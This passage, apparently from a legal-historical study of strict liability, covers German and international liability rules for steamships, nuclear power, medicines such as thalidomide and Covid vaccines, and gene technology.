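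The timing of the German change suggests officials were tidying up the law rather than responding to a new danger. Germany introduced compulsory motor insurance in 1939, extended railway liability to property throughout the country in 1940 and revised aircraft liability in 1943. The Nazi government made these changes without a free parliament, so they are poor evidence of what electricity companies or their victims could have achieved in an open debate.

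The electricity and gas rule still left gaps. In the late 1970s a bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag proposed extending strict liability to all lines carrying electricity, gases, steam or liquids.

### Steamships

The drafters of the 1871 liability Act considered steamships and decided that no new rule was needed for them. According to Brüggemeier, they argued in the official reasons for the bill that Article 451 of the Commercial Code already made shipowners liable. He points out that this article made owners liable only for wrongs committed by their crews.

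If a ship's boiler exploded because a stoker had carelessly let the water run low, the shipowner had to pay. If it exploded because of a hidden flaw in the metal, no crew member was at fault and the victim had no claim under Article 451. A railway company would have been liable in the same situation. The French tugboat explosion that killed Teffaine was of this second kind.

Still, the existing rule covered a lot. A shipowner was liable for the crew's fault even if he had chosen and supervised them carefully, whereas the civil code later let a chauffeur's employer escape liability by proving such care. So one of the main reasons for the motor car Act of 1909 did not apply to ships. Cargo owners had long had stricter protection, which was the model for the Prussian railway rule, and crews received accident insurance in 1887. The main gap was for passengers and outsiders hurt in accidents that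 were not the crew's fault.

This gap may have been too small to create much pressure for reform, which could explain the omission in 1871 without assuming that shipowners had unusual political influence. In mines and factories, by contrast, the existing remedies worked badly and heavy industry resisted strict liability.

Existing remedies do not fully explain why Germany never returned to liability for steamships. Switzerland put inland shipping and railways under the same liability Act in 1875, four years after Germany had left ships out. The German legislature later passed statutes on cars and aircraft because those machines were new, and by then the steamship was old.

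## Nuclear power: the German Atomic Energy Act of 1959 and the Paris Convention of 1960

Germany passed its Atomic Energy Act on 23 December 1959, about eighteen months before its first nuclear power station supplied electricity. Western European governments signed the Paris Convention on nuclear liability on 29 July 1960, when only Britain and France among them were generating nuclear power. The drafters had little evidence about reactor accidents beyond a 1957 fire in a British military reactor at Windscale, which had contaminated milk over some 500 square kilometres.

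The nuclear industry wanted a liability statute because it could not get reactors built without one. Prussia had also legislated early for railways, but no railway company had asked to be strictly liable.

### Why the industry wanted a statute

The problem first arose in the United States, where Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. American insurers formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than they had ever offered for a single risk. A government report of March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. General Electric and Westinghouse, which built the reactors, told Congress that they could not stake their companies on a risk of that size.

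Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act required operators to buy the private insurance available, committed the government to another 500 million dollars, and capped total liability for one accident at the sum of the two, 560 million dollars. It left liability to be determined under state law, but the insurance and the government's commitment covered anyone a court might hold responsible. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call economic channelling, a victim could still sue the maker of a faulty valve, and the operator's cover would pay.

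European utilities wanted to buy American reactors, so they faced the same demands from suppliers. Their governments also had reason to act together, since radiation crosses borders and no national insurance market was large enough to cover the risk. They agreed on the Paris Convention, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) administers. The NEA's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989) contains the treaty text and an official explanatory memorandum, both as revised in 1982. According to the preamble, the treaty is meant to ensure adequate compensation for victims and to keep liability from hindering the nuclear industry's development.

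The first purpose of the German government's draft Act, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Ergänzung des Grundgesetzes* (1956), was to allow and promote nuclear research and the peaceful use of nuclear energy "as free and unhindered" as possible. The second was to protect life, health and property. The draft required applicants for a reactor licence to make adequate provision for paying damages. It depended on a constitutional amendment that failed in 1957, and several German states passed provisional laws. The federal Act replaced these laws and the remaining occupation law on 1 January 1960, according to Joost's *Factsheet Energierecht* (2015).

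### Strict liability and its exceptions

Under the Paris Convention, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for death, injury and property damage if the victim proves that a nuclear incident caused the harm. The convention's explanatory memorandum justifies liability without fault on the grounds that nuclear activities are especially dangerous and that their technical complexity makes negligence hard to prove. It also cites a long European tradition of liability for dangerous activities, which by 1960 included the statutes on railways, cars and aircraft.

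Neither force majeure nor the act of a third party is a defence because, according to the memorandum, the operator can take whatever precautions are possible, while potential victims cannot protect themselves at all. Originally there were two exceptions, for war or insurrection and for "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The drafters regarded these events as the responsibility of the nation as a whole.

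That reasoning is stronger for war than for natural disasters. An operator can't stop an invasion, but it chooses where to build and how high to make the sea wall. National law could remove the exception for natural disasters, and Germany and Austria reserved the right to make their operators liable even for accidents caused by war.

Victims still have to prove causation. The Convention helps them only where a nuclear incident and a non-nuclear accident together cause damage that cannot reasonably be separated, in which case all of it counts as nuclear damage. Someone who develops cancer years after a release gets no such help, even though causation is hard to prove when radiation is only one of many possible causes.

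### One liable person

The Convention places all liability on the operator, whom a public authority designates in advance, usually through the licence. Victims cannot sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied a defective part. The operator can recover its payments from that company only if their contract allows it. Without such a contract, it can recover only from an individual who caused the damage intentionally, not from that individual's employer. Some proposals for AI liability would copy this rule, known as legal channelling.

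The NEA memorandum gives two reasons for channelling liability to the operator. First, victims need not find out which of many firms was responsible, and the firms need not fight lengthy lawsuits against each other. Second, channelling makes better use of scarce insurance. Suppose insurers will risk no more than 60 million on any one site. If the operator, the designer and a pump maker each need a policy against the same accident, the insurers have to divide the 60 million among the three. With channelling, the operator can be insured for the full 60 million.

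Placing liability on the operator gives suppliers less reason to be careful. A pump maker that saves money on testing pays nothing to the victims, even if its pump causes the accident. An operator could demand a right of recourse in the contract, but a utility buying one of the first reactors had very few manufacturers to choose from and little power to insist. Without that right, safety depends on the operator's checks, the regulator and the supplier's concern for its reputation.

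The memorandum states that suppliers "should be exempted from liability". This exemption can benefit victims when insurance is scarce, but scarcity does not explain why a large manufacturer with its own assets should never pay. Economic channelling would also have spared suppliers the need for separate insurance. Germany used this approach until 1975, when it ratified the Convention and adopted its stricter form of channelling.

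### The cap and the compulsory cover

The Paris Convention's standard cap on an operator's liability was 15 million units of account per accident. A unit was originally worth one US dollar and later one special drawing right (SDR). States could set a higher or lower cap, depending on what insurance their operators could get, but not less than 5 million units. Operators had to hold insurance or another guarantee for the same amount as the cap. Insurers had to give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling, and could not cancel cover for nuclear material while it was in transit.

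The cap existed because the worst accident could cost more than any earlier one, and operators would struggle to find cover for it. The 1909 caps on car owners' liability had the same rationale, but the nuclear cap protected the operator much more thoroughly. Unlike a German motorist or an airline under the Warsaw Convention, a nuclear operator owes nothing beyond the fixed amount, even if it caused the damage intentionally.

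The drafters considered removing the liability cap where the operator was at fault. They decided against it because nobody had enough experience of running reactors to define gross negligence, and they feared that courts would interpret the term broadly. They added that unlimited liability could ruin the operator "without affording any substantial contribution to compensation".

Requiring cover equal to the liability cap ensured that there would be money to pay victims, which German law had failed to do for cars between 1909 and 1939. If an insurer went bankrupt, or a first accident used up the policy, the state had to ensure the full amount was still available. The fund did not cover damage to the plant itself, because a wrecked reactor could have used up most of the money. A single court heard all claims from one accident so that the total stayed within the cap and victims shared the money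 fairly.

The drafters knew that the money for compensation might run out, and the memorandum accepts that the state may have to intervene in a catastrophe for "social and psychological reasons". A supplementary convention, signed in Brussels in 1963, added public money, first from the state where the liable operator's installation is located and then from all its members jointly.

### Time limits and small risks

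Victims originally had ten years from the accident to sue. Insurers did not want to hold reserves for decades against claims of unknown size, and the cause of an illness becomes harder to prove over time. The NEA memorandum calls the limit a compromise between victims and operators, but many radiation-induced cancers appear more than ten years after exposure, so people could lose their claim before they became ill. States could extend the limit only if they arranged cover for the extra years.

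The special rules apply only where ordinary liability law works badly. The Convention excludes finished radioisotopes for hospitals and industry because, although they can injure people, they could hardly cause a catastrophe and ordinary insurance covers them. It excludes uranium mining because mining mainly endangers its workers. States may set a lower liability amount for small research reactors, so that operators don't have to pay for more insurance than the risk justifies.

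Because technology was bound to change, the drafters let a committee of the member states, by unanimous agreement, add new kinds of installation to the Convention and remove ones that pose little risk. The committee has released some plants undergoing decommissioning and some disposal sites for low-level waste. Fusion is still outside the Convention, but the NEA's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the current version of the memorandum, notes that the committee could add it. The German legislature, by contrast, had to amend its list of dangerous machines itself.

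### Germany: from a cap to unlimited liability

The German Act of 1959 capped liability at 500 million marks, about eight times the standard amount in the Paris Convention at the exchange rate of the time. No insurer would cover that much, so the federal government indemnified the operator for damages beyond its own cover, up to the cap. Victims were therefore better protected than the Convention required, but taxpayers bore part of the risk.

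In the 1970s the government proposed to double the cap to a billion marks and raise the maximum compulsory cover from 120 million to 500 million. The bill was partly meant to stop German victims from losing protection when Germany ratified the Convention. The public indemnity for claims that the operator's cover did not pay was then up to a billion marks. According to a Bundestag paper from the 1990s, the federal government bore 75 per cent of any such payment and the Land (federal state) where the plant stood bore 25 per cent.

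An Act of 22 May 1985 abolished the cap from 1 August that year. The maximum cover stayed at 500 million marks, but operators were now liable with their own assets for any claim that neither the cover nor the state paid. According to another paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, members of parliament asked how unlimited liability would affect the price of nuclear electricity, and the government replied that its introduction in 1985 had not led to an increase. This is unsurprising, since operators did not have to buy more insurance and the new liability would cost them money only after a very large accident.

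Unlimited liability also had exceptions. The amending bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, kept ceilings for damage in other countries, including one of 300 million SDR for certain treaty states. German operators are liable even for accidents caused by war or exceptional natural disasters, but only up to the amount of the state's indemnity.

Since 2002 the maximum compulsory cover has been 2.5 billion euros. For the large power stations, insurers provided about a tenth of this, and the operators' parent companies jointly promised the rest. Germany shut its last three power reactors in April 2023, but plants being decommissioned still need cover in proportion to their danger. By 2006 the first purpose of the *Atomgesetz* (juris, 1959) had become to bring nuclear electricity generation to an orderly end.

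### Switzerland and Austria

Switzerland introduced unlimited liability in 1983, two years before Germany, and continued to channel liability to the operator. Cover totalled a billion francs, with private insurers providing the first part and the federal government the rest. The government charged operators for its share, whereas the German indemnity was free. Switzerland had signed the Paris Convention but was not bound by it for decades. According to the NEA, it ratified only the version with the 2004 amendments, which sets a minimum for the operator's liability and no longer requires a maximum.

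Austria signed the Convention but never ratified it. Its Nuclear Liability Act of 1999 covers damage to people and property from the radiation of nuclear installations, nuclear material or radionuclides, according to JUSLINE's *§ 1 AtomHG 1999 Geltungsbereich* (1999). Liability is strict and unlimited. The Act does not channel liability to the operator alone, so a victim can also sue a supplier under ordinary product liability law.

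Austria could do this without risking a domestic nuclear power industry, because it had none. Voters had rejected the country's only completed nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, in a 1978 referendum. Austria was mainly concerned about accidents at foreign plants near its border, and wider liability would fall mostly on foreign companies. We therefore cannot learn from the Austrian Act whether suppliers would build reactors without channelling. The German and Swiss reforms are more informative about caps, because both countries had working reactors and kept running them after removing the caps.

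### The amounts since 2022

The members of the Convention agreed on a major revision in February 2004, but it came into force only on 1 January 2022, according to the NEA's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. Part of the delay arose because the European Union's member states had to ratify together.

| | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's liability per accident | 15 million SDR (about 18 million euros) as the standard maximum | At least 700 million euros; states may require more or set no limit |
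| Low-risk installations | As little as 5 million SDR | As little as 70 million euros |
| Transport | As little as 5 million SDR | As little as 80 million euros |
| Time to sue for death or injury | Ten years | Thirty years |
| Time to sue for other damage | Ten years | Ten years |
| Grave natural disaster | Released the operator, unless national law provided otherwise | No longer releases the operator |

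EU Monitor calls the higher amounts the most significant improvement. The revised Brussels convention, the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party Liability In The Field Of Nuclear Energy*, adds public money to bring the total to 1.5 billion euros per accident. If a state sets a lower amount for a research reactor and an accident there does more damage than expected, the state has to cover the difference, up to 700 million euros.

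The revision also extended operators' liability to the cost of cleaning up the environment, reasonable preventive measures such as evacuating a city, and some purely economic losses. In the NEA's example, fishermen who cannot sell contaminated fish can claim, even though they did not yet own the fish in the sea, but the shop that supplies the fishermen cannot. A hotel cannot claim either if its guests stay away because of a rumour and no radiation has escaped. Operators remain liable for damage caused by terrorist attacks of any scale.

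### Fukushima

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 shows how far these amounts fall short of the cost of a disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total at 21.5 trillion yen, including 8 trillion for dismantling the plant, which would not count as damage to others under the Paris Convention. The remaining 13.5 trillion, for compensation, decontamination and storage of contaminated soil, came to about 110 billion euros at the exchange rate of the time. The operator's minimum of 700 million euros would cover 0.6 per cent of this, and the full 1.5 billion would cover 1.4 per cent. In 2023 the government raised its estimate again.

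Japanese law made the operator alone liable, without limit, and required cover of 120 billion yen per site, less than one per cent of the 13.5 trillion. The operator, Tepco, would have gone bankrupt without help. The government set up a public body that advanced the money, took a majority of Tepco's voting shares, and began recovering its advances from Tepco and the other nuclear utilities, a process spread over several decades. Because the state decided to keep Tepco in business, victims received far more than either the cover or the company's assets at the time could have paid.

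Japanese law also contained two of the Convention's original rules, and both came up after the Fukushima accident. The first, worded as in the Convention, released the operator from liability after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". Tepco could have argued that the tsunami was such a disaster, but the government considered that the exception did not apply. The second rule, channelling, made the operator alone liable. Because of it, thousands of people who sued the reactor suppliers, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, lost their case.

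### The cap as a subsidy

Critics argue that a cap subsidises nuclear power, because victims or taxpayers bear the losses above it. A simple estimate of the yearly subsidy per reactor is

subsidy = probability of a major accident in a year × (damage − amount the operator pays)

If a reactor accident causes 110 billion euros of damage and the operator pays 700 million, 109.3 billion is left uncovered. For a reactor that produces 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, one such accident per 100,000 reactor-years amounts to a subsidy of about 1.1 million euros a year, or 0.01 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industry safety studies have often reported even lower probabilities. By 2011, however, two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate the subsidy is 15 million euros a year, or 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

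Published estimates vary far more than this. In 2008 the US Congressional Budget Office valued the American cap at about 600,000 dollars per reactor a year, less than one per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. In 2011 the consultancy Versicherungsforen Leipzig, working for the German renewable energy association, estimated that full insurance would cost between 0.14 and 67.30 euros per kilowatt-hour. The highest figure assumes that insurers would have to accumulate trillions of euros within ten years, so it reflects the impossibility of insuring the worst case more than the expected cost of accidents. The American figure may be too low, because it relies on small accident probabilities and leaves out what investors would charge to bear the risk.

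The German indemnity was still a subsidy after the cap was removed, because the state charged nothing for it. A bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag would have abolished the free indemnity and raised compulsory cover to 10 billion marks.

Defenders of caps reply, as the drafters did in 1960, that an uncapped claim against an insolvent operator is worth no more than the operator's assets. Suppose an accident costs 110 billion euros and the operator has 10 billion in assets besides its insurance of 700 million. Victims would get 700 million with a cap and at most 10.7 billion without one, which is less than 10 per cent of the loss. Removing the cap would therefore not secure full compensation, as its defenders say, but it could bring victims another 10 billion euros. Their argument is stronger for a company that owns little besides one reactor, a more realistic description of operators in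 1960 than of large utilities today. But a utility can still limit the assets available to victims by putting each reactor into a subsidiary that owns little else, unless the parent has to guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

The cap also affects safety. An operator with 10 billion euros to lose has more reason to prevent a disaster than one whose liability is limited to its insurance cover, although any operator risks losing its plant. Once the damage exceeds everything the operator owns, a higher legal liability creates no further incentive.

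Since 1975, the United States has required every power reactor operator to contribute a fixed amount per reactor if an accident at any one plant exhausts that plant's insurance. Together, the insurance and these contributions would now provide about 16 billion dollars. Like the German accident associations of 1884, the scheme makes careful firms pay for careless ones. Because a single accident could cost each operator well over 100 million dollars per reactor, operators have a strong reason to watch how the others run their plants.

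## Medicines and gene technology: German statutes of 1976 and 1990

When legislators passed the nuclear statutes, they knew what radiation does to people, though not how often reactors would fail. With a new medicine or a genetically modified organism, the danger itself may be unknown. In law, a development risk is a danger that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at release. Fault liability gives victims nothing for such a risk, because it is not careless to miss a danger that nobody could have known about. Germany made drug companies liable for development risks in 1976, after a disaster, and did the same for gene technology in 1990, although no disaster had occurred there.

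### Thalidomide and the failure of the fault route

Chemie Grünenthal sold the sedative thalidomide in West Germany as Contergan from October 1957 until November 1961. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to children with missing or shortened limbs and damaged organs. The drug affected about 5,000 children in Germany, many of whom died as infants.

To win damages, a family had to prove that the drug had caused the malformation and that the company should have known of the risk. Grünenthal disputed both. German law did not require tests on pregnant animals, and the Medicines Act of 1961 required manufacturers only to register new medicines, so a manufacturer could argue that it had followed usual industry practice.

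Prosecutors charged several of Grünenthal's staff, and the trial opened in May 1968. In April 1970, during the trial, the company agreed to pay 100 million marks if the families gave up their claims. The court dropped the case that December, reasoning that any guilt was minor and the public no longer had an interest in a verdict. No court ever decided whether the company owed damages.

Parliament passed an Act in December 1971 that put Grünenthal's money and 100 million marks of federal money into a foundation, with part of it set aside for other disabled children. The Act also extinguished all claims against the company, including those of families who had not accepted the settlement. The Constitutional Court upheld this in July 1976. At first the foundation paid lump sums of up to 25,000 marks and pensions of up to 450 marks a month. The company's contribution ran out in 1997, and taxpayers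 have financed the pensions since.

Thalidomide was probably not a pure development risk. Doctors had reported nerve damage in adult patients from 1959, and the company kept promoting the drug as safe. A civil court might well have found the company at fault for that. The case is better evidence of how hard fault was to prove than of how often a danger is undiscoverable.

German judges had already eased the burden of proving fault for some products. In November 1968, in a case about a contaminated vaccine that had killed a farmer's chickens, the BGH held that once a victim shows that a product was defective, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault. This rule helps the victims of a bad batch, but not people harmed by a medicine made exactly as intended, if the manufacturer can show that nobody knew of the danger.

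### The terms of § 84

The new Medicines Act of 24 August 1976 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über den Verkehr mit Arzneimitteln*, 1976) introduced official authorisation for medicines and liability without fault. The government had proposed a compensation fund financed by manufacturers, but parliament preferred strict liability backed by insurance. The liability covers medicines dispensed since 1 January 1978 (Lexmea, *§ 118 AMG*).

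Under § 84, a company must pay when a medicine it put on the German market kills someone or injures them more than trivially. This applies only if the medicine, when properly used, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable, or if the harm resulted from a label or leaflet that did not reflect medical knowledge.

The first condition is that the medicine's risks outweigh its benefits. Suppose that a medicine prevents 1,000 deaths per million patients and kills ten through a side effect stated on the leaflet. The benefit justifies the risk, and the families of the ten get no compensation. If the medicine later turns out to kill 2,000 per million, the company has to pay, even if no test available at release could have revealed this.

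Development risks are covered because courts weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks using present knowledge. *Nutzen-Risiko-Abwägung eines Impfstoffs* (2025), which dismissed a claim over a vaccine, sets the relevant date at the last oral hearing. It adds that the worse the illness and the better the medicine works, the more serious the side effects patients have to accept. In *Schadensersatzansprüche wegen Corona-Schutzimpfung (Comirnaty)* (2024), the Munich appeal court (OLG München) weighed benefit and risk across all patients, so a medicine that was bad for one person can still pass the test.

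German lawyers call § 84 strict liability, but it is much narrower than the railway rule, under which a company could not escape liability by showing that railways did more good than harm. § 84 looks more like the defect test in product liability, applied with hindsight.

The second condition covers bad information and, as the Munich court noted, requires two causal links. The medicine must have caused the injury, and correct information must have been able to prevent it, for instance because the patient would have refused the drug. The condition does not cover unknown side effects, which no leaflet could have mentioned.

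### Caps and the insurers' pool

The 1976 Act capped liability at 500,000 marks per person, or a pension of 30,000 marks a year. For all the victims of one medicine together, the limits were 200 million marks, or 12 million a year. The limits are now 600,000 euros or 36,000 a year per person, and 120 million or 7.2 million a year for all victims together.

The total limit would matter most in a disaster. The thalidomide foundation recognised about 2,800 victims. If they had all claimed under the new Act, which was written in response to thalidomide, the limit of 200 million marks would have given each of them about 71,000 marks, or the yearly limit would have given each a pension of about 4,300 marks a year. That is better than the company's settlement of some 36,000 marks per victim, but it would not have supported a severely disabled person for life. To recover more, victims would have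 had to prove fault, for which there is no cap.

As with nuclear power, companies must hold insurance or a bank guarantee up to the caps. Side effects are harder to insure than car accidents because the losses are not independent. A hidden flaw in a popular medicine injures everyone susceptible to it, and thousands may have taken it before anybody notices. No single German insurer wanted to carry 200 million marks of risk on one product, so the insurers formed a reinsurance pool for drug companies. The company's own insurer kept a first layer of the risk, and the pool carried the rest.

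### Should anyone pay for the undiscoverable?

The main objection to liability for development risks is that it cannot prevent the harm, since nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger. The liability then works only as insurance, which is expensive because insurers have no data for pricing it. Companies might also drop medicines whose benefit to the public far exceeds what patients pay for them.

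What a company knows about a product's dangers depends partly on how hard it looks. Under fault liability, further tests may only reveal a danger that the company would then have to act on. A company that must pay even for harm from dangers it did not know about has a reason to find them early. Shavell makes this point about safety research, and it applies more strongly to medicines than to most products because the manufacturer controls most of the trials and receives the reports of side effects. The argument holds only for dangers that further tests would have found. For other dangers, the case for liability rests on fairness, because the first patients bear a risk that benefits later ones.

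The legislature accepted the second argument for medicines and the first for most other products. German product liability law lets manufacturers plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, a defence that comes from the EU directive of 1985. That law does not apply to medicines covered by § 84. It is hard to say whether § 84 held back drug research. The German industry carried on, but few victims ever won damages, so the rule can't have cost it much.

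### Why few claims succeeded

Most claims failed because patients could not prove causation. Thalidomide's injuries were rare and distinctive, but most side effects look like common illnesses. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people of a certain age have a heart attack each year, and a painkiller raises this to 15 among its users. The painkiller causes five of the 15 heart attacks, but nobody can tell which five, so each patient has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the drug. German courts require the judge to be convinced of the cause, so all 15 patients lose and the company pays no compensation, even for the five heart attacks its drug caused.

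The painkiller Vioxx came close to this. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw it in 2004, it roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, so about half of the heart attacks and strokes among users would have occurred without it. Merck settled the American claims for $4.85 billion, but German claimants generally lost.

In the early 1980s, clotting products made from donated blood infected well over a thousand haemophiliacs in Germany with HIV. The cause of the illness was clear, but many patients had used products from several companies and could not show whose had infected them. After a parliamentary committee investigated, parliament set up another foundation in 1995, with 250 million marks from the federal government, the states, the manufacturers and the Red Cross. For the second time, a fund had to compensate the victims of a drug disaster, although this time a strict liability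 statute was already in force.

The reform of 2002, which also narrowed the defence for motorists, tried to repair this in two ways. One was a presumption of causation. If the medicine was capable of causing the harm in the circumstances of the case, the law presumes that it did. The judge looks at the dose, the timing, the pattern of injury and the patient's earlier health. The manufacturer defeats the presumption if something else was equally capable of causing the harm, but it can't normally point to another medicine. That last rule would have helped the haemophiliacs, but not a heart attack patient who smoked, because smoking can also cause a heart attack.

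The presumption thus works best for patients with few other risk factors. In recent vaccine cases, courts have expected claimants to describe their earlier illnesses, other medicines and risk factors before the presumption applies.

Another change was a right to information under § 84a. If facts suggest that a medicine caused the harm, the patient can demand that the manufacturer disclose the medicine's known effects, side effects and suspected cases, and can also request information from the authorities. Fiedler (2026), in *Arzneimittelhaftung*, describes this right as a way to help victims set out the conditions of a damages claim. The reform also added damages for pain and suffering, and required the company to show that the harmful effects did not come from the medicine's development or manufacture.

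### The Covid-19 vaccine cases

The Covid-19 vaccination campaign produced the largest test of § 84 so far, and the lower courts mostly dismissed the claims. A court in Munich held in 2024 that the benefits of BioNTech's vaccine outweighed its risks, given what was known at the time. In *Kein Schadensersatz und Schmerzensgeld nach Corona-Schutzimpfung* (2025), LG Nürnberg-Fürth treated the European Commission's unconditional authorisation as binding on the civil courts, so the judges did not have to weigh benefit and risk themselves.

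This second approach would defeat much of the purpose of § 84, which covers mainly medicines that need an authorisation and was meant to make companies pay when an approved medicine turned out worse than expected. In defence of the approach, regulators keep reviewing the data and can withdraw an authorisation, so one still in force at the time of the trial reflects more than the knowledge at release. But a victim's claim would then depend on whether the regulator had already withdrawn the authorisation.

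Courts also disagreed about how much a claimant has to show to get information. In April 2024 the Bamberg appeal court ordered AstraZeneca to disclose what it knew about a rare clotting disorder to a woman who had suffered a thrombosis and fallen into a coma after her vaccination. The Munich appeal court was stricter in *Mögliche Ansprüche wegen Impfschaden nach dem AMG (hier verneint)* (OLG München, 2025), requiring the claimant to show at the outset that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. That is nearly circular, since a claimant who could show this would have less need of the information.

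The BGH rejected the strict test on 9 March 2026 (case VI ZR 335/24). osna.fm, a German news site, reports that the link only has to be plausible, and that a claimant can be entitled to information even when the evidence points more towards other causes. In the painkiller example, each of the 15 patients could now demand the company's data, even though the chance that the painkiller harmed them is only one in three. The BGH also found that wrongly refusing the information had affected how the lower court treated the damages claim, because the woman might have been able to use the data to add supporting facts.

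Other courts soon followed. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that the Hamm appeal court ordered a court in Arnsberg to reopen a case against BioNTech, which the Arnsberg court had dismissed without calling a medical expert. Paying for a lawsuit is another obstacle. In November 2026 the BGH overturned a Düsseldorf judgment in a dispute over whether a legal-expenses insurer had to pay for a suit against a vaccine maker, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Rechtsschutz bei möglichen Impfschäden?* (2026).

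The March ruling makes the first step easier but leaves the benefit-risk test in place. A claimant could now obtain the data, prove that the vaccine caused the injury, and still lose because the vaccine did far more good than harm overall. The data will probably be most useful for showing that the company knew of a side effect and left it out of the leaflet.

Liability for mistakes in giving the injection or advising the patient depends on fault, and in a separate line of cases the BGH has placed it on the state. Eibl and Schulenburg explain that, under a judgment of 9 October 2025, doctors who vaccinated against Covid up to 7 April 2023 were exercising a public office, so patients normally cannot sue them. At the end of November 2026 the BGH held that the federal government is the body to sue over vaccinations given in doctors' practices under the regulation of August 2021, as APOTHEKE ADHOC's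 *Bund haftet für Corona-Impfschäden* reports.

Under a separate no-fault scheme in German law, the state pays a pension to people with lasting injuries from officially recommended vaccinations. They must show that the vaccine probably caused the injury, but not that the vaccine was worse than it should have been. This scheme fits the rare victim of a good vaccine much better than § 84 does, since the community asked that person to take the risk. But its benefits are limited, and the manufacturer doesn't pay them.

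### Gene technology: an Act before any accident

In 1984 the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology, the deliberate alteration of an organism's genetic material. Its January 1987 report covered liability as well as safety rules. Nobody had yet recorded an injury caused by a modified organism, but there was concern that one might escape, multiply and do irreversible harm.

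In November 1989 the highest administrative court of the state of Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from running a plant that made insulin with modified bacteria. It held that nobody could operate such plants until parliament had passed a law permitting them. As with nuclear power, companies needed a statute before they could start, and the statute included strict liability. Parliament passed it as the Gene Technology Act in June 1990.

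The liability rules are in §§ 32 to 37 of the current *GenTG* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz). The operator must pay if traits resulting from an organism's genetic engineering kill or injure someone or damage property. No accident is required, so the operator is also liable for harm from slow, unnoticed spread. The Act has no force majeure defence and no exception for development risks. The victim's own carelessness reduces the damages, but a third party's act does not, so an operator would have to pay even if a saboteur released the organism.

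When damage to property also harms nature, the victim can recover the cost of restoring it, even if this far exceeds the property's value, and can ask for the money in advance. A farmer whose pond has lost its fish and plants could have it restored instead of receiving its low market value. The rule applies only to damaged property, so the Act does not cover harm to wild species that nobody owns.

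Liability is capped at 85 million euros (originally 160 million marks). If the claims from one event exceed this cap, every victim's compensation falls by the same proportion.

### What the victim still has to prove

Many modified organisms come from natural ones that can cause disease, so a person infected by an altered bacterium would find it very hard to show that the alteration made them ill. Once the victim proves that the modified organism caused the harm, § 34 therefore presumes that the alteration was responsible. The operator can rebut this presumption by showing that other properties of the organism were probably responsible.

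The presumption helps victims most when the original organism was harmless. If the organism was already dangerous, the operator can often show that its natural properties probably caused the illness. The presumption also doesn't help the victim prove where the infection came from, which may be the hardest part.

§ 35 of the Genetic Engineering Act gives victims a right to information. If facts suggest that an operator's work caused the harm, the operator must disclose what kind of genetic engineering it carried out and how. The authorities that license and supervise the work have the same duty. Neither has to disclose anything that the law keeps secret or that the operator or someone else has an overriding interest in keeping secret, so a company can resist a request by pleading trade secrets. The Medicines Act did not include a right to information until twelve years later.

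### The cover duty and approved products

Section 36 requires the government to issue a regulation obliging operators to hold liability cover. The obligation would apply to laboratories and plants working at safety levels 2 to 4, where level 1 is the least dangerous, and to anyone releasing organisms into the environment. No government has issued the regulation, so more than three decades later the duty has no practical effect. The federal government, the states and public-law bodies, which include most universities, would be exempt anyway.

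Insurers had no claims data, and the German Act requires the ministry to consider what the insurance market offers when it adjusts the amounts. That may explain why successive German governments did not act. In Austria, according to JUSLINE's *§ 79j GTG Deckungsvorsorge*, the Act itself requires operators to arrange customary cover, and at least 712,200 euros of liability insurance for small releases and for large-scale work at level 3. Although this minimum is less than one per cent of the German cap, Austrian victims can rely on it.

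The widest gap in the operator's liability comes from § 37. Once a product made of or containing modified organisms has official approval for the market, §§ 32 to 36 no longer apply to it, and victims have to rely on product liability law. The Act partly compensates for this by barring the manufacturer that holds the approval from pleading that nobody could have discovered a defect caused by genetic engineering. The victim must still prove a defect, which the operator's liability does not require. Medicines that need authorisation fall under § 84 of the Medicines Act instead.

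The strict rule therefore covers laboratories, factories and field trials, where few outsiders come into contact with the organisms. It stops applying when the product reaches the public, presumably because the approval process has screened out dangerous products. Disputes about this boundary are likely to continue. In late 2024 an association of GM-free food producers commissioned a legal opinion, GGSC's *Zur Haftung von Lebensmittelunternehmen für neue Gentechnik im Falle einer Deregulierung* (2024), on food companies' liability if plants made with newer genomic techniques no longer fall under the ordinary rules.

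No court is known to have awarded damages under § 32. This may be because gene technology in contained facilities is safe, and the absence of any major recorded accident supports that. But the Act excludes approved products, which removed most of the possible cases, and an infection that nobody traced to a laboratory would leave no record either. The lack of awards is also weak evidence on whether liability slowed the industry. Companies complained mainly about the permit procedures, and when parliament amended the Act in 1993 to speed these up, it left the strict liability in place.

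### The judgment of 2010

Under § 36a, which parliament added in 2004, farmers can claim compensation if pollen from a neighbour's genetically modified crop reaches their own crop and they can't sell it or have to label it as genetically modified as a result. They can claim even if the neighbour followed good farming practice. If several neighbours might be responsible and nobody can tell which one was, each is liable for the whole loss unless a court can divide it between them.

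The state of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down this rule, along with a public register of fields planted with modified crops and growers' duties of care. It argued that approved crops had already passed a safety review and could not create the kind of danger that justifies liability without fault. The court upheld all the rules in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010).

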